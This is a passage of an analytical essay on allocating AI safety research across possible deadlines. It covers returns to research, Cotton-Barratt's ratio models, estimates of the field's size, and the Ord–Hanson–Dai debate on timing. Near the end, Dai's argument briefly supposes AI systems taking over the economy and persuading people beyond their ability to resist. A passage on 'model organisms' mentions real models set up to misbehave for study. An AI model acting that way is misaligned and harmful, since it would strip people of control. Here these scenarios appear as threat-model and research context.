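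This is a serious objection to measuring research by the growth of a whole economy. It is weaker against the result for chips, where transistor counts measure progress directly. Patents have the same weakness as theorems, since firms can keep producing them at a steady rate while the average patent becomes less important. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the economy-wide figures are not evidence that researchers are running out of easy discoveries, and defenders of logarithmic returns must rely on narrower cases.

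### Returns to research on AI software

AI research has used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each was a large improvement that developers could make only once.

To measure how quickly such gains run out, researchers mostly use a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, and let E be research effort per year. Then

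dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and λ allows for gains or losses when many people work at the same time. If λ is 1, the equation has a simple solution. A^β grows in proportion to the effort added, so once the starting level no longer matters, ln A equals (1/β) ln r plus a constant. Measured in doublings of efficiency, this is the law of logarithmic returns again.

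In the general case, the return to research effort is λ/β, the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of effort eventually brings. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated this return for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9 but are very uncertain. The widest 90 per cent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, their figures implied a return of just under 1.

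Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also estimate returns of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because they take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year. The result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. Their collected estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples every year, these imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

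Part of the disagreement comes from the growth of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large models much more than small ones, so the measured rate of progress depends on which model is the baseline. Someone who credits researchers with gains that needed bigger computers will overestimate the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists this bias alongside others that work in the opposite direction, such as most estimates leaving out improvements that developers make after the initial training.

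Computing power also matters to a donor who pays only for people. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of the effect of research input comes from the computing power used in experiments. If the number of researchers grows but computing power stays fixed, the return falls to about a third of its usual value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a less careful reading of the evidence. It compares annual spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, whatever was happening to returns on research.

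### Why the same data fit different explanations

In most of this evidence, effort grows exponentially while progress, on some measure, is steady. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, but so would a field in which extra people achieve nothing and progress depends only on the passage of time, for instance because everyone is waiting for better instruments. An extra researcher-year is worth c/r if returns are logarithmic, but nothing if progress depends only on time. Telling these cases apart would require observing what happens when effort changes for reasons unrelated to the state of the field, which is why Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

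Even where more effort clearly helps, productivity can fall for several reasons, and their implications differ when the deadline is uncertain. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, returns depend on the total effort so far, and a field that faces an early deadline will still have easy discoveries left. If rival teams are duplicating each other's work, the loss depends on how many people work at the same time. If regulation has raised the cost of every trial, that cost is the same however much work came before, so having done little work is no advantage in itself.

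Bloom and colleagues didn't separate duplication from depletion. Their main results assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, though they noted that even halving the growth of research effort would leave the downward trend in place. For chips, that adjustment would reduce the 18-fold fall to about fourfold. Their method does allow for less talented recruits, as long as firms pay them less.

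### Young fields

A very small field may have increasing returns. Its first members have no standard tests, no shared data and few colleagues who can check their results, and they must put much of this in place before they can make progress on the field's problems. A field reaches critical mass when it has enough people for each to benefit from the others' work. The first good supervisors have a similar effect, because they make it possible for many students to enter.

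An example shows how long such an advantage might last. Suppose a shared set of tests takes 10 researcher-years to build, produces nothing by itself, and doubles the output of all later work. After r researcher-years, the field has done the equivalent of 2(r − 10) years of useful research. With logarithmic returns, an extra year then adds c/(r − 10), compared with c/r if nobody had built the tests. That makes the extra year worth twice as much at a total of 20 researcher-years, but only 11 per cent more at 100. The tests still raise the field's total achievement at every later date, but they soon make little difference to the value of an extra year.

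There is some evidence that individual teams need a critical mass. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns to scale at some sizes, which implies that some groups were too small. But this result concerns group size, and a field could bring its teams to the right size by merging them, without recruiting anybody. For whole disciplines, the square-root pattern in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics suggests that returns diminish from early on, though more gently than they do later.

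If AI safety behaves like those young disciplines, its steepness may be nearer 0.5 than 1, but the studies of AI above can't establish this. They measure progress in making software more efficient, which can be compared over many years by training cost. A comparable estimate for safety would need a count of relevant work, including work inside companies, and a measure of success that keeps its meaning as AI systems change. The share of deliberately planted faults that an audit catches might be an adequate measure for a single model. But if auditors catch 80 per cent of the faults in one year's model and 60 per cent in the next year's, they may still have learned a great deal, because the second model may have been harder to audit.

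## Why problems needed sooner can deserve more than their probability

In a field of 500 researchers with no deadline, one more researcher-year of work only brings the solution forward by about seventeen and a half hours. With a deadline, that extra work can determine whether the solution arrives in time, but only if the field would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than those seventeen and a half hours.

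That chance is small. Suppose the 500 researchers will have done 5,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline, and the problem's difficulty follows the earlier box from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Judged from the start, their chance of finding the solution in any one year around the deadline is about 1.1 per cent. Their chance of finding it in a particular 17.5-hour period is a five-hundredth of that, or 0.0022 per cent. The formula for the marginal chance of success, 1/(xw), gives the same figure.

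A deadline makes the extra year of work more valuable only if missing it would forfeit enough benefit. If a solution would bring the same benefit every year for a thousand years, and missing the deadline forfeits all of it, then a 0.0022 per cent chance of saving that benefit is worth about eight days of it. That is eleven times the seventeen and a half hours of benefit the extra year would gain without a deadline. If the benefit would last only 50 years, the chance is worth about nine and a half hours, so the extra year is worth less than it would be without a deadline.

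The deadline also matters. If the same 500 researchers had a later deadline, by which they would have done 50,000 researcher-years of work, an extra researcher-year would still bring the solution forward by seventeen and a half hours. But the chance that those hours determined whether the solution arrived in time would be a tenth as large.

### A model with three ratios

In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt used a model to compare work on roughly human-level AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years, or by 2035) with work on AI that arrives "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He left out AI that takes longer because work done in 2015 would probably matter less to it.

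The value of one more unit of work on either problem is p, the probability that people will face that problem, multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to 1/r, where r is total effort.

Work done years in advance may also turn out to be beside the point, because nobody yet knows what the machines will be like. Cotton-Barratt calls this nearsightedness and allows for it with a factor n, which compares the usefulness of a unit of work done now with that of a unit done when AI has nearly arrived. The value of a unit of work is then proportional to p × n / r, and dividing the value for one problem by the value for the other gives

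value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

The effort ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less when total effort is greater. The result gives only the relative value of the two kinds of work, so nobody has to estimate how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth.

The full version of the model has a fourth ratio, which compares how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt dropped it from the simple version because it is rarely large. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would be 2.

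### The estimates of 2015

To see which way the model points, Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for figures.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so on these figures an extra unit of work on AI that arrives soon was worth about three times as much as one on AI that arrives later, even though the colleagues thought AI was only about a fifth as likely to arrive soon as later.

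That number comes from the estimates of very few people, all of whom worked at one institute. They had discussed the probabilities beforehand but not the other two ratios. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could turn a clear preference for the sooner problem into a clear preference for the later one.

If we replace one median at a time with the lowest estimate, the result falls to about 2.6 for the probability ratio, 1.1 for the relevance ratio, and 0.46 for the effort ratio. Only the lowest effort ratio reverses the answer by itself. Using the lowest estimates for all three ratios gives 0.12 and using the highest gives 153, though perhaps no colleague gave either combination.

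Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the result also depends on logarithmic returns. If the steepness is 0.5, the effort ratio of 10 counts only as its square root, 3.2, and the overall result is 1.04, nearly a tie. His second model, in which work today attracts more work later, slightly favoured the later problem.

He concluded that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. The model was only weak evidence that people should pay more attention to AI that arrives soon.

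Cotton-Barratt also considered, without a model, whether people would neglect the early case if left to themselves. They tend to prefer close, concrete problems, which would favour the early case. But they also hate looking silly, and if someone reasonably gives early AI a 1 per cent chance, there is a 99 per cent chance that their twenty years of preparation will seem wasted in hindsight. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence. He also saw a danger in overcorrecting, because people could stop listening to a field that had seemed confident of early AI if AI then came late.

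The probability ratio is probably the most dated of these figures. In 2015, the colleague who gave 1.7 was unusual in thinking AI more likely to come within 20 years than in the 50 years after that. By late 2026, Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, addressed an audience who think superintelligence might be only a year or two away. Once the early case is the likelier one, probability alone favors work aimed at it. But the argument from diminishing returns then applies to nearer dates, such as three and twelve years away.

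### Three years or twelve

Suppose people have done 4,000 researcher-years of relevant work on a problem, and this total grows by 25 per cent a year. It will reach about 7,800 in three years and about 58,200 in twelve. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year is therefore worth 7.45 times as much if the deadline is three years away than if it is twelve years away.

If work done now is equally relevant to both dates, a unit aimed at the early date is worth more as long as that date is more than about 13 per cent (1 divided by 7.45) as likely as the late one. If the early date has a probability of 20 per cent and the late one 80 per cent, the early date is a quarter as likely, and work aimed at it is worth about 1.9 times as much. With a steepness of 0.5, the factor falls from 7.45 to 2.7, and the early date has to be more than about 37 per cent as likely.

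The 4,000 researcher-years cancel out of the comparison, so a field ten times as large, growing at the same rate, would give the same factor of 7.45. If total effort grows at a steady rate, the factor depends only on that rate, the steepness and the number of years between the two dates. With logarithmic returns and 25 per cent growth, each additional year until a deadline reduces the value of work aimed at it by a fifth.

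The factor depends heavily on the growth rate. The table lists the factor and the number of researchers the field would need in the twelfth year for each growth rate.

| Yearly growth of total effort | Factor, logarithmic returns | Factor, steepness 0.5 | Researchers in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.7 | 11,600 |
| 50% | 38 | 6.2 | 173,000 |

Readers can use the last column to check whether an assumed growth rate is too optimistic. A small field can grow by 50 per cent a year for a while, but after twelve years at that rate it would need about 130 times its original workforce. Extending a recent growth rate to a distant deadline is therefore likely to exaggerate the case for favouring problems with an early deadline.

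### How large the AI safety field is

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety differ several-fold, mainly because they count different things. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, estimated that about 800 more people were in complementary roles, but was very unsure of that figure.

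80,000 Hours has since published a higher estimate, quoted in Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI. Suppose that means 3,000 people, three years after the first estimate. Their number has nearly doubled every year if the new estimate counts the same sort of people as the original 400, or grown by about 36 per cent a year if it also includes those in complementary roles.

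According to Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The first three companies called the figures too low but would not supply their own. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across all its key teams, so a count of safety staff would miss much of it. But Glass.ai also counted people on temporary fellowships and outsiders paid to look for software faults, so its figure could be too high in places.

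The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of people working on safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition of safety and found about 600 papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, an increase of about 50 per cent a year. Neither rate is a good guide to how fast effort grew, because the conferences in Silva's sample accepted almost three times as many papers of all kinds in 2025 as in 2020, and researchers who already worked on related questions may have started to describe their work as safety.

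Job advertisements also suggest rapid growth. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that demand for AI safety staff had risen by 91 per cent in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. That figure covers policy and product jobs as well as research, and some of the posts will stay empty.

These counts roughly support the 4,000 researcher-years in the example. If the number of people rose smoothly from 400 to 3,000 over three years, they did about 3,900 person-years of work, though not all of it was research. The example also assumes only 1,000 researcher-years in the coming year, which is low if the field now has 3,000 people. If 3,000 people work on the problem next year and their number then grows by 25 per cent a year, total effort reaches about 15,400 researcher-years by the early date and 166,600 by the late one, which raises the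 factor from 7.45 to 10.8.

More funding could make past growth a poor guide to future growth. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about hiring at Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. The job advertisements that Segye Ilbo describes offer salaries of $350,000 to $500,000. At $500,000 a year, $10 billion would pay for 20,000 researcher-years, five times the stock in the example.

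The timing of the work that money funds matters as much as the amount of money. If all 20,000 researcher-years come between the two deadlines, they raise the late total to 78,200 and the factor to 10. If half of them come before the early deadline, the factor falls to 4.4. The post describes a shortage of people who can find and vet projects, which makes a delay more likely.

None of the counts helps estimate the other two ratios, because the size of the field isn't evidence of how likely an early deadline is or how much of today's research will still be relevant in twelve years.

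### When total effort is uncertain

Nobody knows how much work, r, a field will do before its deadline, so the model has to average 1/r over the possibilities. Dividing 1 by the average r gives an answer that is too low.

Suppose a field will do either 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years of work before its deadline, with equal odds. An extra unit of work is worth ten times as much if the total is 10,000, so ten-elevenths of its expected value comes from that possibility. The average of 1/r, where r is the total, is 0.000055, the same as if the total were certain to be about 18,000. Someone who used the average total of 55,000 would undervalue the extra work by a factor of about three.

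This matters most for the late case, because the further off a deadline is, the harder it is to predict what others will do. In the three-year and twelve-year example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the field loses its funding and stalls at 10,000 researcher-years before the late deadline. An extra unit aimed at the late date is then worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 39,300 researcher-years instead of 58,200. This reduces the advantage of the early case from a factor of 7.45 to about 5.

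Averaging the ratio itself is also a mistake, and Cotton-Barratt warns against it. Suppose the early total is certain to be 7,800 and the late total is equally likely to be 10,000 or 100,000. The late total is then either 1.3 or 12.8 times the early one, which averages to about 7. But dividing the expected value of an extra unit in the early case by its expected value in the late case gives only 2.3.

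### Work that helps at more than one date

A good deal of research would be useful whether the deadline came early or late. Its value is the sum of what it contributes at each possible date:

value ∝ sum over all dates T of p(T) × n(T) / r(T)

Here p(T) is the probability that the deadline falls at T, n(T) is how relevant the work would be then, and r(T) is the total effort by that time. If returns are not logarithmic, r(T) is raised to the power η, the steepness.

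The next table uses the same field, with 4,000 researcher-years of work already done and 25 per cent growth, but with four possible deadlines. It shows how much each deadline contributes to the value of an extra unit of work if that work would be equally relevant at every date.

| Deadline | Probability | Total effort by then | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 7,800 | 38% |
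| 6 years | 20% | 15,300 | 39% |
| 12 years | 40% | 58,200 | 20% |
| 20 years | 30% | 346,900 | 3% |

The two early dates have a combined probability of 30 per cent but provide 77 per cent of the value. So even someone who does general-purpose research and doesn't want to bet on a date should judge a project mainly by how it would turn out if the deadline were three or six years away. A project that would be useless before year 12 loses more than three-quarters of its value.

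The same calculation shows how relevant general-purpose work has to be. In the earlier example, the deadline has a 20 per cent chance of coming in three years and an 80 per cent chance of coming in twelve. Work that is fully relevant at both dates is worth about 1.5 times as much as work that helps only at the early one. General work is usually less relevant at each date than work designed for that date alone, but here it beats specialised early work if it is at least 65 per cent as relevant.

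### When the conclusion weakens or reverses

An early deadline may leave too little time for the work to succeed. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks there may be only a year left in which most people can affect the outcome. The episode cites a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for cases where little time remains. If one year remains, someone who needs three months to move into AI safety has nine useful months, and waiting another month loses over 10 per cent of what that person could still do. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that produces results quickly.

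The formula gives the value of one researcher-year, but someone considering a career change can contribute more researcher-years if the deadline is later. In the example, a person who needs three months to switch can contribute 0.75 researcher-years to a total of 5,000 if the deadline is one year away. If it is three years away, they can contribute 2.75 to a total of 7,800, which is more than twice as large a share. With twelve years, they can contribute 11.75 to a total of 58,200, a smaller share than with three years. For a person who will stay until the deadline, three years is therefore a better case than one or twelve.

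For research, the cut-off can be sharper. A project that takes four years contributes nothing if the deadline is in three, however small the field is. But a project doesn't need a high chance of finishing in time to be worth choosing. If the two dates in the example are equally likely, a project for the early date is still the better choice even when it is only one-fifth as likely to be ready in time as a project for the late date.

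The earlier exception for problems whose difficulty is fairly well known applies here too. Suppose difficulty follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 50,000 researcher-years, and researchers are 95 per cent sure that it lies between about 19,000 and 133,000. The field will have done only 7,800 researcher-years of work by the early deadline, and an extra unit is worth about 126 times as much in the late case. If the 95 per cent range widens to between 7,000 and 355,000, an extra unit is again worth more in the early case, by a factor of about 1.3. So the exception applies only when researchers know the difficulty to within a factor of a few.

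Much of the early advantage disappears if the field does the same amount of work each year. At a constant 1,000 researcher-years per year, the totals in the example are 7,000 and 16,000, and the factor is only 2.3. If all other work stopped tomorrow, the totals would be equal and there would be no advantage.

An early deadline that people can see coming may also attract more work. Suppose alarm brings in an extra 10,000 researcher-years before the three-year date, but nothing similar happens before the twelve-year date. The factor then falls from 7.45 to 3.3. Rodriguez asks people to leave other important causes for AI safety because time may be short. If many do, each person's work will count for less if time does turn out to be short, which is the possibility that made them switch.

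Some work can't be targeted specifically at the early or late case. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the 2015 forum post that announced the model, asked what research for the early case would look like and whether anyone could distinguish it from research for the late case. The respondent suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working out how to contain such systems, and collecting high-quality data on human values in case machines turn out to learn values easily. The respondent conceded that all of these could prove useless.

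The distinction can be useful even if it isn't sharp. Suppose work designed for either date is half as relevant at the other, and the early date again has a 20 per cent chance. Aiming at the early date is then worth about 1.2 times as much as aiming at the late date, compared with 1.9 times if each piece of work helped only at its own date. Overlap that is equal in both directions narrows this gap but never makes the late date the better target.

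The model also assumes that the stakes are the same at both dates. As noted on the EA Forum, risks that emerge later might be larger. If missing the late deadline would do eight times as much damage as missing the early one, that roughly cancels the factor of 7.45, and the comparison depends almost entirely on probability and relevance.

### Risks spread evenly over time

The chance of a large asteroid strike is roughly the same every year, so the probability of a strike in any early period is not in dispute. If we divide the future as Cotton-Barratt does, the next 20 years contain 0.4 times as much of this risk as the 50 years after them.

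Suppose that a working defence, once developed, protects against every later strike, and that its difficulty is uncertain enough to make returns logarithmic. If total effort grows by 2 per cent a year, an extra unit of work is worth 0.77 times as much against strikes in the first 20 years as against strikes in the following 50. If effort grows by 5 per cent a year, the ratio is 1.8. So even when the risk is steady, the near future deserves some extra weight, but how much depends on how fast other people's work will accumulate.

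In practice, planners rarely have to choose between dates, because a survey that finds dangerous asteroids, or a tested way to deflect one, would help against a strike in either period. They can also estimate what a survey will cost and how many objects it will find. When people know that much about a problem, Cotton-Barratt advises modelling its difficulty directly instead of relying on the logarithmic curve.

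## Working now or later: better knowledge against growing capacity

AI safety researchers in 2014 had to prepare for machines that nobody had built, so they risked spending years on a design that would never be used. Research on deflecting asteroids doesn't carry this risk, because asteroids will not have changed by 2060 and a method that works today will still work then. The risk of preparing for the wrong design is a reason to wait. But someone who joined the field in 2014 also had time to recruit others, who could recruit more, and that is a reason to start early. Both considerations also affect how much extra weight an early deadline deserves.

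### Why early research can miss its target

Nearsightedness, the factor n in the model with three ratios, has several causes. Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that she should have worked on policy, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she left more to luck than she needed to by starting so early.

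Later researchers may also have better tools. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", named after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study. Researchers set up small test environments in which a real AI model misbehaves, then measure which remedies work. In 2014 no model was capable enough for this, so people could only reason about how such systems might behave.

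For all these reasons, Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. No single reason is likely to reduce the value that much. The forum post *Which questions can't we punt?* considers a question with an even chance that far more work later will make today's work unnecessary, which only halves the value of working on it now. Reducing the value to a tenth takes several doubts combined, such as four independent ones that each remove 44 per cent of the remaining value.

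### What gains from an early start

Course-setting means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction, and redirecting it if not. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it would do better with people who can move between risks. Each year it delays the change, it trains more people too narrowly.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in someone's abilities that takes little effort to keep up. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has longer to use it. Political influence is also worth more when gained early, as are improvements to an organisation, especially any that make it less likely to collapse.

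Growth is work that leads to more work later. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation will buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruitment can increase the supply of labour faster, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Recruitment can't keep up this pace forever, since it slows once the people most likely to join have joined. A movement that grows too fast may also lose its original values or fall apart.

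Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and trained people, because they can go to whatever problem turns out to matter. Ord therefore advised building capacity first and thought this should take up most of the next decade. The best career advice might at first be to recruit, then to build up flexible resources, and only later to become a technical specialist.

Ord allows some exceptions besides research that has to start early because its steps must be done in sequence. People may need to do some specific research to find out whether a risk is real. Early results can make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take it up, and a movement that stays entirely abstract for decades will have trouble keeping its supporters. In these cases, Ord values early research for its effect on the field's direction or growth, so someone who follows his advice would choose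 projects for that effect, even if other projects were more likely to solve part of the problem.

### When today's work grows with the field

Cotton-Barratt's first model compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, and assumed that extra work doesn't change what anyone else does. His second model adds growth by assuming the opposite extreme, that a problem attracts attention in proportion to the work it has already received. Total effort then grows exponentially, so raising the work done so far by 1 per cent also raises the total at every later date by 1 per cent.

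With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the date of the deadline drops out. What matters instead is how much work people have already done on the problem, which Cotton-Barratt calls h. One more researcher-year is a 1 per cent increase for a field that has done 100 and a 0.1 per cent increase for a field that has done 1,000. The comparison becomes

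value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon).

Five of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated the last ratio. Their answers ranged from 1 to 10. The median was 3, meaning that the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one. Multiplying this by the median probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so a unit of work on the later problem was worth about one and a half times as much as one on the sooner problem. Under the first model, work on the sooner problem had been worth about three times as much.

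Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second model is biased towards the later problem because it lets growth continue for up to 70 years without levelling off. It also assumes that work on one problem never helps the other grow, and he wasn't sure which problem this favoured.

The comparison is probably biased towards the later problem, because someone who trains to deal with AI in 2030 can still work on AI in 2060 if 2030 passes safely, but the reverse is impossible. If half of the growth that comes from work on the sooner problem carries over to the later one, the ratio of sooner to later rises from 0.66 to 1.16, which puts the sooner problem slightly ahead.

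Cotton-Barratt also concluded from the model that work on the later problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should choose what kind of work to do with that in mind.

### Both effects in one formula

Cotton-Barratt left his two models separate, but joining them takes just a few steps. Suppose total effort on a problem is r₀ today and grows at a continuous yearly rate g, reaching r₀e^(gT) at a deadline T years away. With logarithmic returns, one more unit of fully relevant work at the deadline has a value proportional to 1/(r₀e^(gT)).

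A unit of work done today will not count as exactly one unit by then. Nearsightedness reduces it at a yearly rate δ, which leaves e^(−δT). Follow-on growth, meaning the extra work that today's work leads to, increases it at a yearly rate k and so multiplies it by e^(kT). Multiplying everything by the probability of the deadline, p(T), and dropping r₀ because it is the same for every date gives

value today of work aimed at T ∝ p(T) × e^(−(g + δ − k)T).

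If g + δ is greater than k, early deadlines deserve more weight than their probability alone implies. If the two are equal, only probability matters, and if k is greater, late deadlines deserve the extra weight. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, k equals g and δ is zero, so the date has no effect, as expected. If returns diminish less steeply than logarithmically, g must be multiplied by the steepness, η.

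Nearsightedness is a reason to wait before doing research for a distant deadline. But for someone who is going to do research this year anyway, it is a reason to aim at a near deadline, because she can see more clearly what that deadline requires. In his reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt adds that some other disaster or upheaval may ruin long-term preparations before anyone can use them. A 1 per cent chance of this each year adds about 0.01 to δ.

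Ord did not say how many years his guesses covered. If we spread both over 25 years, a fall to a tenth of the value gives δ of about 0.09, and one hour becoming a hundred gives k of about 0.18. The table uses these rates to compare a deadline three years away with an equally likely one twelve years away. A figure above 1 means work aimed at the early date is worth more.

| Kind of work | δ | k | Field grows 10% a year | Field grows 25% a year |
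|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a specific problem | 0.09 | 0 | 5.4 | 17 |
| Recruiting people who can switch problems | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Recruiting people to one specific approach | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 3.3 |

Two people who agree on when AI will arrive should therefore plan for different dates if they do different jobs. Someone doing specific research should concentrate on the early date, while a recruiter in a slowly growing field should aim for the late one. Recruitment favours the late date only while recruiters bring in new work faster than the field grows, that is, while k exceeds g. But k is unlikely to stay far above g for long, because if everybody's work attracted followers at a rate of 0.18, the field would grow at least that fast.

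Ord's advice depends on the time available. At the same rates, an hour of general recruitment now is worth a thousand times as much as an hour of specific research now if the deadline is 25 years away, about 28 times as much if it is 12 years away, and 2.3 times as much if it is three years away. These figures use the most optimistic reading of his guesses, since he also wrote more cautiously that early growth work could produce ten times as much value. With a three-year deadline, research is probably worth more, because a recruit who needs two years of training would contribute very little in the time left.

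Some people recommend growing the field faster even though they think time is short. The early-2026 post *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work needed to align AI with human intentions, and that at the current pace they will not finish in time. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying more time. On the figures above, recruitment is a good response if it brings in people who are useful within months, or if the attempt to buy time succeeds.

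### How uncertain the rates are

Estimates by Cotton-Barratt's colleagues imply a much lower δ than Ord's guess does. Their median estimate was that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to AI that arrived soon as to AI that arrived later. The midpoints of the "soon" and "later" periods are 10 and 45 years away, which gives a δ of about 0.012. Ord's guess implies a δ eight times as high, which would make the ratio 25. The highest ratio any colleague estimated was 3.

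They may not have been measuring quite the same thing. Ord's list of reasons includes the chance that others would have done the work anyway, but the formula already allows for other people's work through g, so including it in δ would count it twice. If Ord's tenth comes from four equal doubts, leaving this one out lowers δ only to about 0.07, so most of the disagreement remains.

The lower figure for δ doesn't reverse the conclusion about early deadlines. The same colleagues thought total effort would be ten times as great in the later case, which corresponds to a g of about 0.066 over the same 35 years. Early deadlines keep their extra weight unless k is above about 0.08. That margin is safe for research that attracts few newcomers, but it may not be for work on building up the field.

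People who want to slow AI development face the same uncertainty, since they need to know how much more a year shortly before the critical systems appear is worth than a year now. The post *Slowing AI crunch time* concludes that the later year is generally worth more, but that how much more is unclear even for a particular goal.

### The dispute over premature work

The economist Robin Hanson went further than Ord and also advised against building up the field early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued for waiting because people will know more later and resources saved now will have grown by then. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, and that useful preparation usually starts from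 concrete designs. He also worried that people would learn to ignore public warnings they heard long before the danger was acute.

Hanson accepted that one scenario would justify early work. If a single AI could become vastly more capable almost overnight, with no warning, people would have to prepare in advance. If the expected wait is two centuries and the leap is equally likely in every year, it has a half per cent chance of happening next year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to act on. But he thought this scenario unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps, so he expected plenty of warning.

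In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he had drafted in 2017, Wei Dai gave other reasons to start early. An AI with the right values may cost more to design and run, so if the first capable systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up. AI systems could also take over the economy at a pace that is gradual by their standards but too fast for people to solve the problem. Dai doubted that property rights would protect people from machines far more capable than they are. Even if those rights held, he saw no way to protect his own mind from an AI that was extremely good at persuasion.

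Hanson replied in the comments that solving problems mostly takes resources, not time, so people could save now and spend heavily once the danger became visible. Until then, he thought, a few people should track the problem and warn everyone else if the danger was getting close. He distrusted calls for a larger effort because researchers in most areas want more money for their own work.

Dai answered that researchers cannot be saved for later as money can, because a researcher who does something else this year does not add to the number available in ten years. Saving money wouldn't help much either, Dai argued, because the field was already short of talented people and donors would give plenty once the danger was clear. Dai also thought the safest approaches depended on philosophical problems that might take a century to solve, so starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless.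 Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use and expected useful work to become possible once people could see the actual systems.

Another commenter argued from diminishing returns that if sudden and gradual arrivals are equally likely, and a gradual one would give enough warning to attract ten times the funding, today's donors should fund preparations for a sudden one. More reluctant donors can cover the gradual case later.

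Much of the dispute depends on when the deadline will fall. At Ord's rate of nearsightedness, research done now for a deadline a century away is worth a ten-thousandth as much as research done just before that deadline. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the deadline is ten years away and a 95 per cent chance that it is a hundred years away, more than 99 per cent of the value of today's research comes from the ten-year case, even before we allow for the growth of the field. So someone who agrees with Hanson about the distant case still has a reason to fund some research for the near one.

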